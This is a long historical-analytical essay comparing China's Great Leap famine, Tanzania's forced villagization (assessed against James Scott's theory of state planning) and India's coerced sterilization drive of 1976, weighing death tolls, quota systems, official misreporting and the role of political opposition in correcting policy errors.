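Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. They differ mostly over how many deaths officials failed to register and how many people would have died in normal years. The lower the assumed normal death rate, the more deaths count as excess. The historian Frank Dikötter reached the highest figure by adding about half to another scholar's estimate of 32.5 million, because local archives often recorded more deaths than the published county histories. Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter assumes a normal death rate of 10 per thousand. The rate just after the revolution was probably about 25, and he thinks the Communists could not have cut it so far in under a decade. If they had, they would have saved more than thirty million lives before the famine, which would not fit Dikötter's wholly hostile account. Ó Gráda's earlier article treats 25 million as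 no less plausible than 15 million.

The timing of the deaths is clearer than their total. The table compares official death rates with the 1956–1957 average of 11.1 per thousand and converts the difference into excess deaths by assuming a population of 650 million. Because officials missed many deaths, the last column scales the same yearly pattern up to the demographer Peng's estimate of 23 million.

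| Year | Official deaths per 1,000 | Excess per 1,000 | Excess deaths at official rates (millions) | Scaled to 23 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1959 | 14.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 1960 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 1961 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1962 | 10.0 | none | none | none |

These figures are rough, and the last column assumes that officials missed the same share of excess deaths every year. Even so, about four-fifths of the excess deaths came in 1960 and 1961, after the 1959 Lushan conference.

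Better decisions at Lushan could not have prevented all of the deaths, because the communes had already planted too little grain. Kasahara and Li used county records to estimate how the food left in a county affected its death rate, and then calculated what would have happened under different policies. They find that if the state had taken the same share of the harvest in 1959 as in 1957, excess deaths in 1960 would have been 61 per cent lower. Applied to the figures in the table, that is between six and nine million lives. The estimate depends on a statistical model, and taking less grain would have meant less food for the cities, but it is still a reasonable indication of how many lives were at stake in those three months.

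### Fixed quotas and the deaths in productive regions

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that provinces that produced more grain per head had higher death rates during the famine, although the two had no clear connection in ordinary years. They also argue that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine. If both findings are right, neither a food shortage nor a state that took too much from everyone can explain the famine by itself. Something must have left food very unevenly distributed among villages.

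Their explanation is how the state set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's delivery in advance, based on past harvests, and did not lower it when the harvest fell. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the quota for 1959 depended on output from 1957 or earlier. The state aimed to take everything above what villagers needed to eat and sow, so productive regions delivered a larger share of their crop.

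An invented example shows the effect. Regions A and B have equal populations, and each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year.

| Kilograms per person | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota, set in advance | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, 20 per cent lower | 320 | 200 |
| Left after delivery | 120 | 150 |

In a normal year, villagers in both regions keep 200 kilograms of grain each. In the bad year, both regions lose a fifth of their crop, which is 80 kilograms per person in A and 50 in B. The state still takes its full quota, so the villagers bear the whole loss. A, the more productive region, is left with 120 kilograms per person, while B has 150.

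The country still has enough food. Suppose the quotas feed a city half the size of either region, with the surplus going to exports and reserves. For every two people in A, there are two in B and one in the city. These five people need 1,000 kilograms in total, and the four in the regions have produced 1,040. If officials knew the true harvest, they could feed everyone by taking 120 kilograms a head from A and nothing from B, but they could not do that with quotas based on an old harvest.

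In this example villagers are short of food on average, since they keep 135 kilograms each. Meng and colleagues use an example closer to their finding about China. Two rural regions each need 100 tons of food, and after a bad harvest the more productive one keeps 94 tons and the other keeps 107. The countryside as a whole has just enough, but people in the more productive region starve because the government does not let them move or buy food elsewhere.

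False reports make this worse. If officials in region A had claimed a harvest of 450 kilograms per person and the state had believed them, the quota would have been 250, leaving villagers with 70. But Meng and colleagues point out that officials also had reasons to underreport, to keep grain for their villages or for themselves. A quota that does not depend on this year's report gives them less reason to lie in either direction. A government that cannot trust its own officials may therefore prefer a rigid rule, even though it is dangerous when harvests fail.

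Meng and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by comparing each province's expected harvest, predicted from its earlier output and growth, with an estimate of its actual harvest. They based the estimate of the actual harvest mostly on weather, land and population, because officials had falsified the harvest figures. Death rates rose as the gap between expected and actual output grew. Meng and colleagues conclude that the quota system caused between 32 and 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

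Meng and colleagues' claim about average food supplies is less secure than it looks. They calculate that the rural population kept about 2,330 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest. By their estimates, 804 calories would prevent deaths and 1,871 would support heavy labour and healthy children. The 804 figure is very low, and they adapted it partly from an American experiment on men who had volunteered to be underfed. The grain that villages kept also had to supply seed and animal feed. The demographer Peng reports that rural people consumed about 183 kilograms of grain each in 1959 and around 150 a year from 1960 to 1963. At Meng and colleagues' conversion rate, 150 kilograms a year is about 1,470 calories a day. The average villager could probably have survived on that, but not in good health, and it left little margin for anyone who got less than the average.

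The regional pattern is also open to question. Meng and colleagues estimate that a province with twice the grain output per head of another had only about 10 per cent more deaths during the famine, other things being equal. Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, had the highest output per head of the provinces with good records and hardly any excess deaths in 1960. Ó Gráda found that provinces with lower incomes and larger crop losses suffered more. Both results can be true, since a province can grow plenty of grain and still be poor, but they suggest different explanations, quotas for the first and poverty for the second.

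County records give the quota account some independent support. Kasahara and Li found that collection responded less to the current harvest during the Leap than in other years. They estimate that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27 per cent lower if the state had set 1959 deliveries by its 1957 rules.

### Ignorance, ambition and wilfulness

The quota account is about information, and it could apply to a well-meaning government that learned of bad harvests too late. Two other accounts put more blame on people.

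Some provincial leaders may have collected more grain to win promotion. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that the alternates collected more grain and that more people died in their provinces. In 2023 the journal's editors warned that the paper may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are no longer available, so we should not rely on its figures. Kung had retested the idea in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) by comparing officials just above and just below the line between the two ranks, and he again concluded that ambition had raised grain collection. The party's own investigators left better evidence for the more general claim that officials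 lied and used violence to protect their careers, which they documented in one county after another.

In the other account, a 2006 article, Bernstein argues that Mao had already learned what extreme policies did to peasants and wilfully ignored it after Lushan. This accuses Mao of more than ignorance but less than deliberate mass killing.

At a party meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, Mao said that when food was short it was "better to let half the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Some scholars take this as proof that he accepted death on an enormous scale. Bernstein regards it as hyperbole and notes that Mao showed concern about starvation both before and soon after. Mao had just said that spreading resources evenly would ruin the Leap, so he may have been talking about industrial projects. But subordinates could take him literally. A poster that soon appeared in Shandong,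 in the east, said that he had ordered half the population to starve.

The best evidence that the leaders did not know the scale of the famine in 1960 is how they reacted when they found out. Mao changed his policy after the Xinyang report, and Liu changed his mind after a trip home. These reactions would be hard to explain if both men had known all along. Local authorities also kept news from reaching them. Bernstein counts six cases in the documents in which they intercepted letters to the provincial or national leadership. A county party secretary in Guizhou, in the south-west, had the police withhold a hundred letters. A local propaganda official had written one of them to Mao about false reports and mass starvation, and was sentenced to hard labour.

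Kasahara and Li found that grain exports raised deaths more in counties that were far from a railway or had few party members, where higher officials would have found it hardest to check reports of hunger. This is further evidence that poor information worsened the famine, but it is only suggestive, because relief also travels more easily by rail.

Ignorance alone does not easily explain other evidence. In 1959 the grain left in the countryside fell by nearly 23 per cent while the cities' allocation rose by 14 per cent. The leaders may not have known how many villagers were dying, but they were choosing to feed the cities first. They also kept exporting grain. According to Bernstein's article, Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths in the spring of 1960 but didn't apply enough pressure to stop them. In his later review, Bernstein writes that Mao had essentially forgotten the issue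 until October. The earlier account is more damaging because it means Mao had some warning and let months pass.

The most important evidence, though, is that Mao himself had identified political pressure on officials as a major cause of the deaths in late 1958, before Lushan. After Lushan he applied that pressure again, more harshly, to the same officials. He did not need accurate figures for 1960 to foresee what would happen. By punishing Peng Dehuai, he also taught officials that it was dangerous to send him those figures, so his later ignorance was largely his own doing. Ó Gráda calls such failure "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" and distinguishes it from knowingly starving millions. "They knew and continued" better describes the first half of 1959, but during the following winter the leaders seem not to have known the scale of the disaster.

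### What was centralized?

In 1957 and 1958 China's central government handed many factories, and much of its control over planning and finance, to the provinces, which complicates the view of the Great Leap as a failure of centralized power. It also relaxed its controls on hiring, which helps explain why so many peasants left the fields so quickly. The communes took over functions that had belonged to several offices. But a small committee at the top of the party still set grain quotas for each province, and officials at each level divided them among the places below.

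Local officials clearly affected who lived, because those with a good deal of discretion could protect people or make the famine much worse. In 1960 the official death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 18.4 in neighbouring Jiangsu, although both provinces were under the same national leadership. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) uses county records to argue that Mao and the central leadership were not solely responsible. He agrees that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths and that the weather played only a small part.

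Criticism had also become far more dangerous. In early 1957 the party invited intellectuals to speak freely, then punished many of them in the Anti-Rightist campaign. The campaign also removed many capable officials, including statisticians who might have noticed that the harvest figures were absurd. By the time provinces and communes gained their new powers, their leaders had strong reasons to exaggerate and few to object.

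Silencing criticism seems to have mattered more than handing power to local officials, although the two changes are hard to separate because they came almost together. Between the winter of 1958 and the autumn of 1959, the administrative system changed little, but officials became much less free to criticize. While Mao was himself complaining about abuses, they could report hunger and ask for smaller deliveries. After Lushan, the same officials, in the same posts, reported that food was plentiful and searched houses for hidden grain. Handing power to local officials did harm mainly because they answered only to their superiors. India also left most famine relief to state and district officials, but newspapers and opposition politicians were watching them.

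The Leap moved power from ministries in Beijing to the provinces, but for peasants it centralized power, taking it from households and villages and giving it to communes of thousands of families. Before 1958 a family could decide how much of its own grain to eat in November and how much to save for March. By the end of that year a commune official made that decision, and if he got it wrong, others would go hungry before he did. In 1962 the government moved control over work and income from the communes down to small production teams, where the people who managed the harvest also depended on it for food.

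## Tanzania's planned villages and Scott's account of state planning

Mao punished people who warned him about the Great Leap Forward. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, was a much gentler ruler who wanted peasants to have schools, clinics and clean water, and who warned his officials against using force. But he also led TANU, the only legal party on the mainland, so no organized opposition could stop him. Tanzania is therefore a good test of whether a well-meaning ruler can correct a large error without such opposition. Despite Nyerere's intentions, his government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976, many by force and often to places where they could not farm well.

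### Scott's argument

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott uses Tanzania as one of his main cases to explain why ambitious state plans go wrong. He notes that a government cannot tax, conscript or help people it cannot find. Officials therefore simplify society by giving people permanent surnames, standardizing weights and measures, and drawing maps that assign each field to one owner. Scott calls the result "legibility". He does not condemn it, since public health and poor relief depend on it. But official records leave out whatever officials do not need to know, and officials with enough power can remake a society to match their records.

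Scott uses the forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony as his model of state planning. Foresters treated a forest as a volume of timber and ignored the fodder, thatch and medicines that villagers took from it. They then planted forests to match this view, with one species in straight rows. The first trees grew well, but later plantings did worse, because the foresters had removed much of what kept the old forest healthy.

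Scott argues that plans for people fail in the same way, because every working society depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers can nearly halt a factory by following its rules exactly. He uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge that comes only from experience, such as a farmer's sense of when to plant in a particular field.

Simplification alone does not cause a catastrophe. Scott names four conditions and writes that "all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster":

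- officials simplify society so that they can see and steer it;
- planners hold a high-modernist belief, meaning confidence that experts can redesign society from above by scientific plan;
- an authoritarian state is willing and able to coerce people;
- civil society is too weak to resist.

### From persuasion to force

At independence in 1961, about eleven in twelve rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Nyerere told parliament in 1962 that the government could not bring schools, hospitals or electricity to isolated homesteads. In 1967 he added the socialist aim that people in *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages would farm partly in common, so that richer farmers would not turn their neighbours into hired labourers. He insisted that nobody could create such villages by compulsion. A few families would move closer together and plant a shared field, and others would join if it went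 well.

This was a reasonable way to test an idea, but the government learned little from its tests. One influential scheme had four bulldozers, nine tractors and 150 labourers for only three hundred settlers, so the government could learn nothing from it about ordinary villages. Most of the settlement schemes of the 1960s failed and closed.

The Ruvuma Development Association was more promising. Local party activists began it in 1960, and it grew to include fifteen communal villages in the remote south-west. Nyerere held up one of them as a model. When officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers, who considered the crop unprofitable, protested through the association. In 1968 the government banned the association and seized its assets. The government thereby lost one of the few organizations that could explain, from experience, what made communal farming work.

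In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in Dodoma, a dry central region, should live in ujamaa villages within fourteen months. There had been a famine the year before, and officials let people know that only those living in the villages would receive famine relief in future. When one village objected to an order to enlarge its communal field, a member of parliament took its side. The authorities barred him from standing again and put the district's party chairman, who had also sided with the village, under house arrest.

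In late 1973 Nyerere ordered the whole rural population to live in villages. Militiamen and soldiers loaded people's belongings onto trucks, and officials burned many houses so that the owners could not return. In African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020), a Maasai herder says that the authorities burned his community's homesteads and that nobody there knew why at the time.

The number of people the government moved is uncertain. Nyerere reported that about 2 million people were living in villages in 1973, 9.1 million in June 1975, and 13 million by 1977. He concluded that some 70 per cent of Tanzanians had moved home in about three years, but his figures don't show this, because officials in some places declared an existing settlement to be a planned village. *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania* (Briggs 1979) notes that in the Rufiji delta they created villages by drawing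 boundaries, without moving anyone. *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (Askew 2008) estimates that about 10 million people moved between 1967 and 1977, twice Scott's minimum of about 5 million. If Scott's figure is closer, more than half of the 11 million people added to the villages between 1973 and 1977 may have stayed where they were.

### Soils, distances and crops

In Dodoma, planning teams had one day to plan each village, and the national campaign gave planners even less time. Planners favoured sites along main roads, where officials could easily reach and inspect the villagers. About 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. Some peasants had relied on land that rivers flooded every year, and officials moved them to poorer soil on higher ground.

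Most people moved ten kilometres or less, but even a short move could separate a family from its fields. Farmers had to walk a long way to usable land and could no longer guard their crops against pests. Crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and cattle disease. Herders such as the Maasai had kept their pastures healthy by moving from place to place, and settling them in one place damaged the land.

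Planners were also mistaken about crops. Farmers often grew several crops in the same field, such as coffee with bananas and beans. Agricultural officers wanted a single crop in straight rows because it was easier to measure and inspect. But evidence was mounting that some mixed planting was productive and good for the soil. On the communal fields, an officer and the village chief usually set the work plan without asking how much labour families could spare. These fields rarely made a profit, so villagers put their effort into their own plots.

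Scott argues that more time and skill would not have saved the campaign, because no government could have gathered all the local knowledge it needed. That is probably true of the details of farming, but anyone living nearby could have told the planners that a site had no water. Many of the worst mistakes happened because officials didn't ask, and they had little reason to ask people who could not refuse to move.

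### Drought and the food shortage

Scott writes that forced resettlement was disastrous for farm output and that Tanzania needed huge food imports from 1973 to 1975. *Tanzania* (1976), a World Bank file of internal memos and reports, puts maize imports at about 22,000 tons in 1973 and 269,000 tons in 1974, roughly as much maize as Tanzanians normally bought in a year. Bank staff, however, blamed the drought of 1973–74.

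The timing at least partly supports them. The state bought most of its maize between July and September, so farmers must have planted much of the 1974 crop within a few months of the order to move, probably before most of them had moved. Imports had already reached 135,000 tons in 1972, before the national campaign began. In 1975 farm output rose by 6.6 per cent, although officials were still moving people.

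Drought was probably the main cause of Tanzania's food shortage of 1974–75, and resettlement made it worse by an amount that is hard to estimate. Lofchie's *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania* (1978) discussed the crisis and the failure of collective farming. In a comment under the same title, Philip Raikes called the article misleading in several respects but agreed that farm policies had contributed to the shortage. Imports, foreign aid and a large relief effort prevented a mass famine.

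### How the policy faded

Nyerere followed the campaign largely through his officials' statistics. One official recalled that he had planned to proceed selectively, but dropped the plan when he heard that another region had almost finished. Officials counted a village as a success even if it was only a few truckloads of angry people beside some surveyors' stakes. They also exaggerated the area under communal farming, much as Chinese officials had exaggerated their harvests.

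Nyerere also saw some of the results himself. When he visited Shinyanga, in the north-west, in early 1975, he found houses strung along a road for miles and thought that officials had dumped the settlers there. He later conceded that the government had failed to compensate people for their destroyed huts and had sent some to places without water or enough farmland. He complained that some leaders "find it much easier to tell people what to do". But he admitted only errors in how officials had carried out the policy, not that the policy itself was wrong. He said it was absurd to treat such cases as typical, and in 1977 he called the campaign "a tremendous achievement".

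Nyerere had some grounds for pride. In *The village in Mwalimu Nyerere's thought*, the legal scholar Issa Shivji recounts Nyerere's argument that primary education for every child would have been impossible if people had remained scattered. Shivji credits Nyerere's sincerity and devotion with better health, education and water in the villages. The campaign therefore achieved part of what its makers wanted, but it did not produce the modern, communal farming they had expected.

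The government gave up communal farming fairly quickly in practice. According to Lofchie, systematic efforts to establish it stopped in 1975, or perhaps by the end of 1974. He called what remained "villagisation without socialism". The third five-year plan, in 1978, nevertheless called for communal farms again, with work timetables and production targets. Peasants corrected much of the error themselves by neglecting the communal fields. Village leaders did not want to fine their neighbours, so many fields ended up as separate household plots. *Self reliance and the state* (Lal, 2014) describes the whole ujamaa policy as having unravelled by the late 1970s.

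The villages themselves remained, and about fifteen years later a land commission that Shivji chaired found that people had largely accepted them. By then many families had rebuilt their lives there, so their acceptance does not show that they had been right to move or had wanted to.

Foreign lenders did little to stop the resettlement. In a 1961 report, the World Bank had considered "coercive measures" if persuasion failed to change peasants' habits. When the Bank lent Tanzania money in December 1974, its policy discussions with the government concerned crop prices, investment and exports. In July 1976 a Bank official objected to a draft audit's statement that the government was slowing villagization. He accepted that this might be correct, but because the government was sensitive to criticism, he proposed writing that it was "re-examining" the programme. Foreign aid, which exceeded $20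 per person in 1975, helped feed people but also spared the government some of the consequences of its mistakes.

Outside criticism grew only after the food crisis returned in 1980. *Politics and the Food Production Crisis in Tanzania* describes unfavourable reviews in the international press as a whisper in mid-1980 and an uproar by late 1982. That year the government restored elected local government and farmers' cooperatives, which it had abolished in the 1970s. In a 1984 interview, Nyerere named both abolitions as things he would not do again. Both institutions had given rural people a way to organize outside the central bureaucracy, so he came close to admitting that he had removed people who might have corrected him. By May 1985, Talking Drums (1985), a magazine about West Africa, was treating his admission that African socialism had failed as a statement of the obvious.

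Nyerere retired as president later that year. His successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, reached an agreement with the International Monetary Fund in 1986, after years of deadlock, and over the following years the government devalued the currency and ended the state's monopolies on buying crops. Lenders and Nyerere's departure therefore mattered a good deal for prices and trade, but they cannot explain why forced resettlement stopped, because it had ended almost a decade earlier.

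Ethiopia's experience suggests that Nyerere's restraint limited the harm in Tanzania. Ethiopia's military government sent officials to study the Tanzanian villages and began its own full-scale programme in 1985. Within about a year it claimed to have settled 4.6 million people. Scott writes that its rural policy killed hundreds of thousands, though drought and civil war make it hard to assign deaths to any one cause. Tanzanians could often flee, smuggle or neglect the communal fields because their government was too weak to stop them and reluctant to use terror. Nyerere's good intentions probably saved many lives, but he did not halt the campaign when he learned of the abuses.

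### Smallpox and slum clearance

Scott concedes that some tasks, including the control of epidemics, need central direction. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967, the same year as Nyerere's ujamaa policy, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign relied on standardized reports and a vaccine that worked much the same way everywhere, whereas a farming method that suits one valley may fail in the next. Its staff also learned from local experience. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria, they began tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, which later replaced mass vaccination in many places. Some vaccinators in South Asia used force. But staff could hardly miss the campaign's failures, because they appeared as new cases of smallpox, while Tanzanian officials could count a failed village as an achievement.

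Democracies have had high-modernist failures too. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the United States government paid cities to buy and demolish districts they considered slums. In the late 1950s Boston destroyed most of the West End, a working-class neighbourhood of several thousand people. Planners saw old, crowded buildings, but the residents also had low rents, familiar shops and relatives nearby. Nationwide, the programme displaced roughly a million people, disproportionately Black. Congress did not replace it until 1974, so American voters tolerated forced clearance for much longer than Tanzania's campaign lasted.

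This is awkward for Scott, who writes that high-modernist plans could spur reform in parliamentary societies because planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. West Enders could vote, but they were a small minority in their city. In Manhattan, the writer Jane Jacobs and her neighbours were organized well enough to help defeat a planned expressway. A group can be too weak to resist even in a country with a strong civil society. Scott could reply that slum clearance was not a "full-fledged" disaster, but that reply would make his claim about the four conditions hard to disprove, just as Sen's claim about democracy and famine is hard to disprove because it covers only "functioning" democracies.

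An earlier British scheme in Tanganyika, as mainland Tanzania was then called, shows that the people who have to be organized against a bad plan are those who can vote out the government behind it. After the Second World War, Britain's elected government and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to clear three million acres for growing peanuts. They allowed nine weeks to survey the land, much of it from the air. The soil baked hard in the dry season, and the machinery was unsuitable. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer peanuts than they had planted, and they abandoned the project. British taxpayers, who unlike Tanganyikans could vote in Britain, had paid for it, and the waste became a scandal in parliament.

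### Markets and the choice of cases

The economist Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, argues that any economist will read Scott's book as the last stage of a long campaign by Hayek and others in the Austrian school against central planning. Scott rejects the association. He points out that large companies also impose uniformity, and denies that his argument supports leaving everything to markets. Critics can fairly respond that he underrates prices, which let farmers use what they know about their own land without explaining it to an official.

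Tanzania provides some evidence for this. After the shortage, the government raised the price it paid for maize by 52 per cent for the 1974–75 season. Farmers planted more maize and less cotton, and World Bank staff expected cotton exports to fall from 51,000 tons to about 30,000. The price was not the only cause, because the government had also urged people to grow maize and the weather improved. Still, farmers who had resisted years of instructions about what to grow changed their crops within a season. The lost cotton exports also show that officials could set a price badly.

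Scott's choice of cases is a more serious weakness. He mostly studies failures, so he can show that his four conditions occurred together but not how often they occur without a disaster. An early draft included a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American programme of dams and regional development, but he cut it to shorten the book. That chapter would have given him a large scheme in a democracy to compare with Tanzania.

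### Which condition matters most?

In a passage quoted in *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), Scott lists three conditions instead of four, combining simplification and high-modernist ambition into one. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that the book should have been primarily a critique of authoritarianism. The review compares Scott's list to blaming a wildfire on undergrowth, dry weather, wind and an arsonist, as if all four were alike.

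Comparing Tanzania before and after 1973 supports the critic. Nyerere was president throughout, and his officials had much the same faith in tractors and tidy villages. While joining was mostly voluntary, a bad scheme usually harmed only the people in it and then closed. Once he made village life compulsory, policies based on the same beliefs disrupted millions of lives. Simplification cannot explain the change, since the smallpox campaign also simplified. High modernism helps explain why the government wanted planned villages in particular, but people had some protection from the government's mistakes when they could stay at home.

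Officials largely spared Kilimanjaro and the area west of Lake Victoria, however. These regions had the same president, party and police as Dodoma, so coercion does not explain why they escaped. People there already lived close together, and the state needed the income from their coffee and other export crops. They also had more than their share of relatives and neighbours in the senior bureaucracy. Some critics suggested that the more officials a region had produced, the later the campaign reached it. If the critics were right, influence in the bureaucracy protected these regions, whereas a poorer region's objections had led to a house arrest.

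## Coerced birth control in India and China

India and China are the closest to a matched pair among these cases. Both were poor, each had more than 600 million people, and the leaders of both feared that population growth would cancel out economic growth. Indians whom officials had pressed into sterilization in 1976 got the chance to vote out their government within a year, which the Tanzanian villagers moved by their government could not do. China's one-child policy lasted from 1980 until the end of 2015, and Chinese couples never got to vote on it.

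Foreigners encouraged both countries' programmes. *The Emergency Package*, an extract from the historian Gyan Prakash published by Indian History Collective, traces India's programme to an international campaign that began decades earlier, some of whose supporters feared that the poor would outnumber "the fittest and the best". The World Bank's president praised India for acting on its population problem "at long last", according to *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024), an article in Organiser, a magazine hostile to Gandhi's party. China took ideas from abroad rather than money. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first Population Awards to Indira Gandhi and to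 Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's birth limits.

### India's sterilization drive

In June 1975 a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Thirteen days later she used powers in India's constitution to declare a state of emergency, claiming that a protest movement threatened the country's security. India quickly stopped being a pluralist regime as her government jailed opposition leaders, censored the press and postponed the election due in 1976.

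India already had a sterilization programme, and Prakash notes that officials had used coercion before the Emergency. The programme grew after Gandhi's younger son, Sanjay, took up the cause in early 1976. He held no government post, but officials knew he could have them transferred or arrested. That April, a new population policy tied central aid to each state's results and let states pass compulsory sterilization laws (Sur 2022, *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy*). Maharashtra's government passed a bill covering couples with three or more children, but the central government sent it back, so the coercion came mostly through quotas.

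*Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a conference paper based on the records of a later official inquiry, explains how the quotas worked. The health ministry raised the national target by about 70 per cent for 1976–77. State leaders who wanted to please Sanjay then more than doubled it. Uttar Pradesh raised its target from 400,000 to 1.5 million, though it had missed a target of 175,000 the year before. No state had enough health workers to meet its target, so the states gave quotas to teachers, police officers and clerks. Andhra Pradesh expected 20 cases a year from each teacher, and Bihar stopped the salaries of primary school teachers who fell short.

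Indian officials with sterilization quotas looked for people who needed something from them. Citizens had to show sterilization certificates to get housing, irrigation water or subsidized food. Ticket inspectors offered passengers without tickets a vasectomy instead of a fine or jail. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, and arrested its men on false charges. Clinic staff sterilized them all, although doctors objected that some were not eligible.

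*Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, gives the inquiry's totals. Officials reported 2.6 million sterilizations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly twice the ministry's target. The inquiry also received 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. About three-quarters of the operations in 1976–77 were vasectomies. In a survey that Sur cites, 72 per cent of sterilized people said government officials had influenced them, 19 per cent said they had acted on their own initiative, and nobody named the cash payment as a reason.

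### The election of 1977

Newspapers could not report the abuses, but villagers still heard about police raids on nearby villages. Men slept in the fields to avoid the sterilization teams, and some people rioted. The Intelligence Bureau reported directly to Gandhi on public opinion, so the state had detected the anger, though perhaps not the full extent of the harm. Censorship mainly kept local grievances from becoming a national issue.

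In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, freed her opponents and lifted censorship. She expected a divided opposition to lose. According to a history quoted in the blog post *India, 1977*, her opponents had two months to organize. But newspapers could now report what had happened in the sterilization camps. The opposition parties united as the Janata Party and made the sterilization drive a central issue. In one slogan, they urged voters to abolish Indira and save their penises. Bansi Lal, a former chief minister of Haryana and an ally of Sanjay, asked voters there for forgiveness. Gandhi's Congress party lost national power for the first time since independence.

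Pluralism gets only part of the credit, because resistance had not forced Gandhi to call the election. The conference paper quotes the political scientist Christophe Jaffrelot and the historian Pratinav Anil, who conclude that the opposition never came close to toppling her. If she had judged her popularity better, she might have waited. But once she called the election, she could not stop people from using it against her, and she accepted the result.

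It is harder to say how many votes sterilization moved. The table sets the inquiry's figures for six states beside the election results.

| State | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Sterilizations, 1976–77 | Increase | Congress in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 837,000 | 6.5 times | lost every seat |
| Haryana | 58,000 | 222,000 | 3.8 times | lost every seat |
| Punjab | 53,000 | 140,000 | 2.6 times | lost every seat |
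| Andhra Pradesh | 165,000 | 742,000 | 4.5 times | gained seats |
| Tamil Nadu | 271,000 | 570,000 | 2.1 times | gained seats |
| Kerala | 157,000 | 207,000 | 1.3 times | gained seats |

Uttar Pradesh and Kerala fit the view that sterilization caused Congress's defeat, but Andhra Pradesh does not. It had about half the population of Uttar Pradesh and carried out nearly as many operations, yet Congress did better there than before. The number of operations may be a poor measure of how much coercion was used. Congress leaders picked by Indira Gandhi ran most of the northern states and followed Sanjay's wishes, while he had little influence over the southern states. The opposition was also stronger in the north.

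Sur tries to separate these influences by comparing Congress with other parties, before and after the Emergency, in states where sterilizations rose a lot and states where they rose less. He finds that average exposure to the drive lowered Congress candidates' vote share by about 3 percentage points in later elections. The estimate for 1977 alone is about 7 points. In 1984, soon after Gandhi's assassination, Congress did better in the more exposed states.

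His estimates are probably less precise than they look. He calculates his margins of error as if each constituency were a separate case, but he measures sterilization by state, and India had only about thirty states and territories. States with more sterilization may also have had more of the Emergency's other abuses. The sterilization drive almost certainly cost Congress votes in the north, but nobody can say with confidence that it decided the election.

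### What stopped and what survived

The new government ended forced sterilization at once. It renamed the family planning ministry the ministry of family welfare, and in May 1977 it appointed a retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, to lead the inquiry into the Emergency. Sterilizations fell below one million in the following year. In 1978 parliament amended the constitution so that "internal disturbance", the ground Gandhi had used, could no longer justify an emergency. Gandhi did not revive the drive when she returned to power in 1980. India had detected, admitted and reversed the error within about a year of the drive's start.

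India kept using targets and mass camps after the forced sterilizations of the Emergency ended, but later governments turned from men to women. By 2015–16, 36 per cent of couples relied on female sterilization and 0.3 per cent on male, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*. India carried out nearly four million sterilizations in 2013–14, and more than 700 people died after such operations between 2009 and 2012. Many of the women sterilized wanted no more children, but health workers often offered them few other forms of contraception. SLIC's *Mistreatment and Coercion* (2018), a report from an Indian legal-aid group, lists targets, mass camps and missing consent among the continuing violations. Governments had officially dropped the targets, but Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* notes that they came back as "expected levels of achievement".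 The article appeared after more than a dozen women died following operations at a camp in an abandoned hospital in Chhattisgarh in 2014. In 2016 the Supreme Court told the government to phase out such camps within three years.

So voters ended a sudden campaign to sterilize men but tolerated a slower one among poor women for nearly forty years. The conference paper argues that the 1976 drive provoked such anger partly because it threatened men's authority in their families. Sterilizing women did not threaten that authority in the same way, and the deaths came a few at a time, much like those from chronic hunger, which Indian voters also tolerated.

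### The missile scientists

China was already using coercion before the one-child policy. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes the 1970s "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which asked couples to marry later, wait longer between births and stop at two children in the city or three in the countryside. Local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorized pregnancies to have abortions. China's fertility rate, meaning the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates continued, fell from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.8 by the end of the decade.

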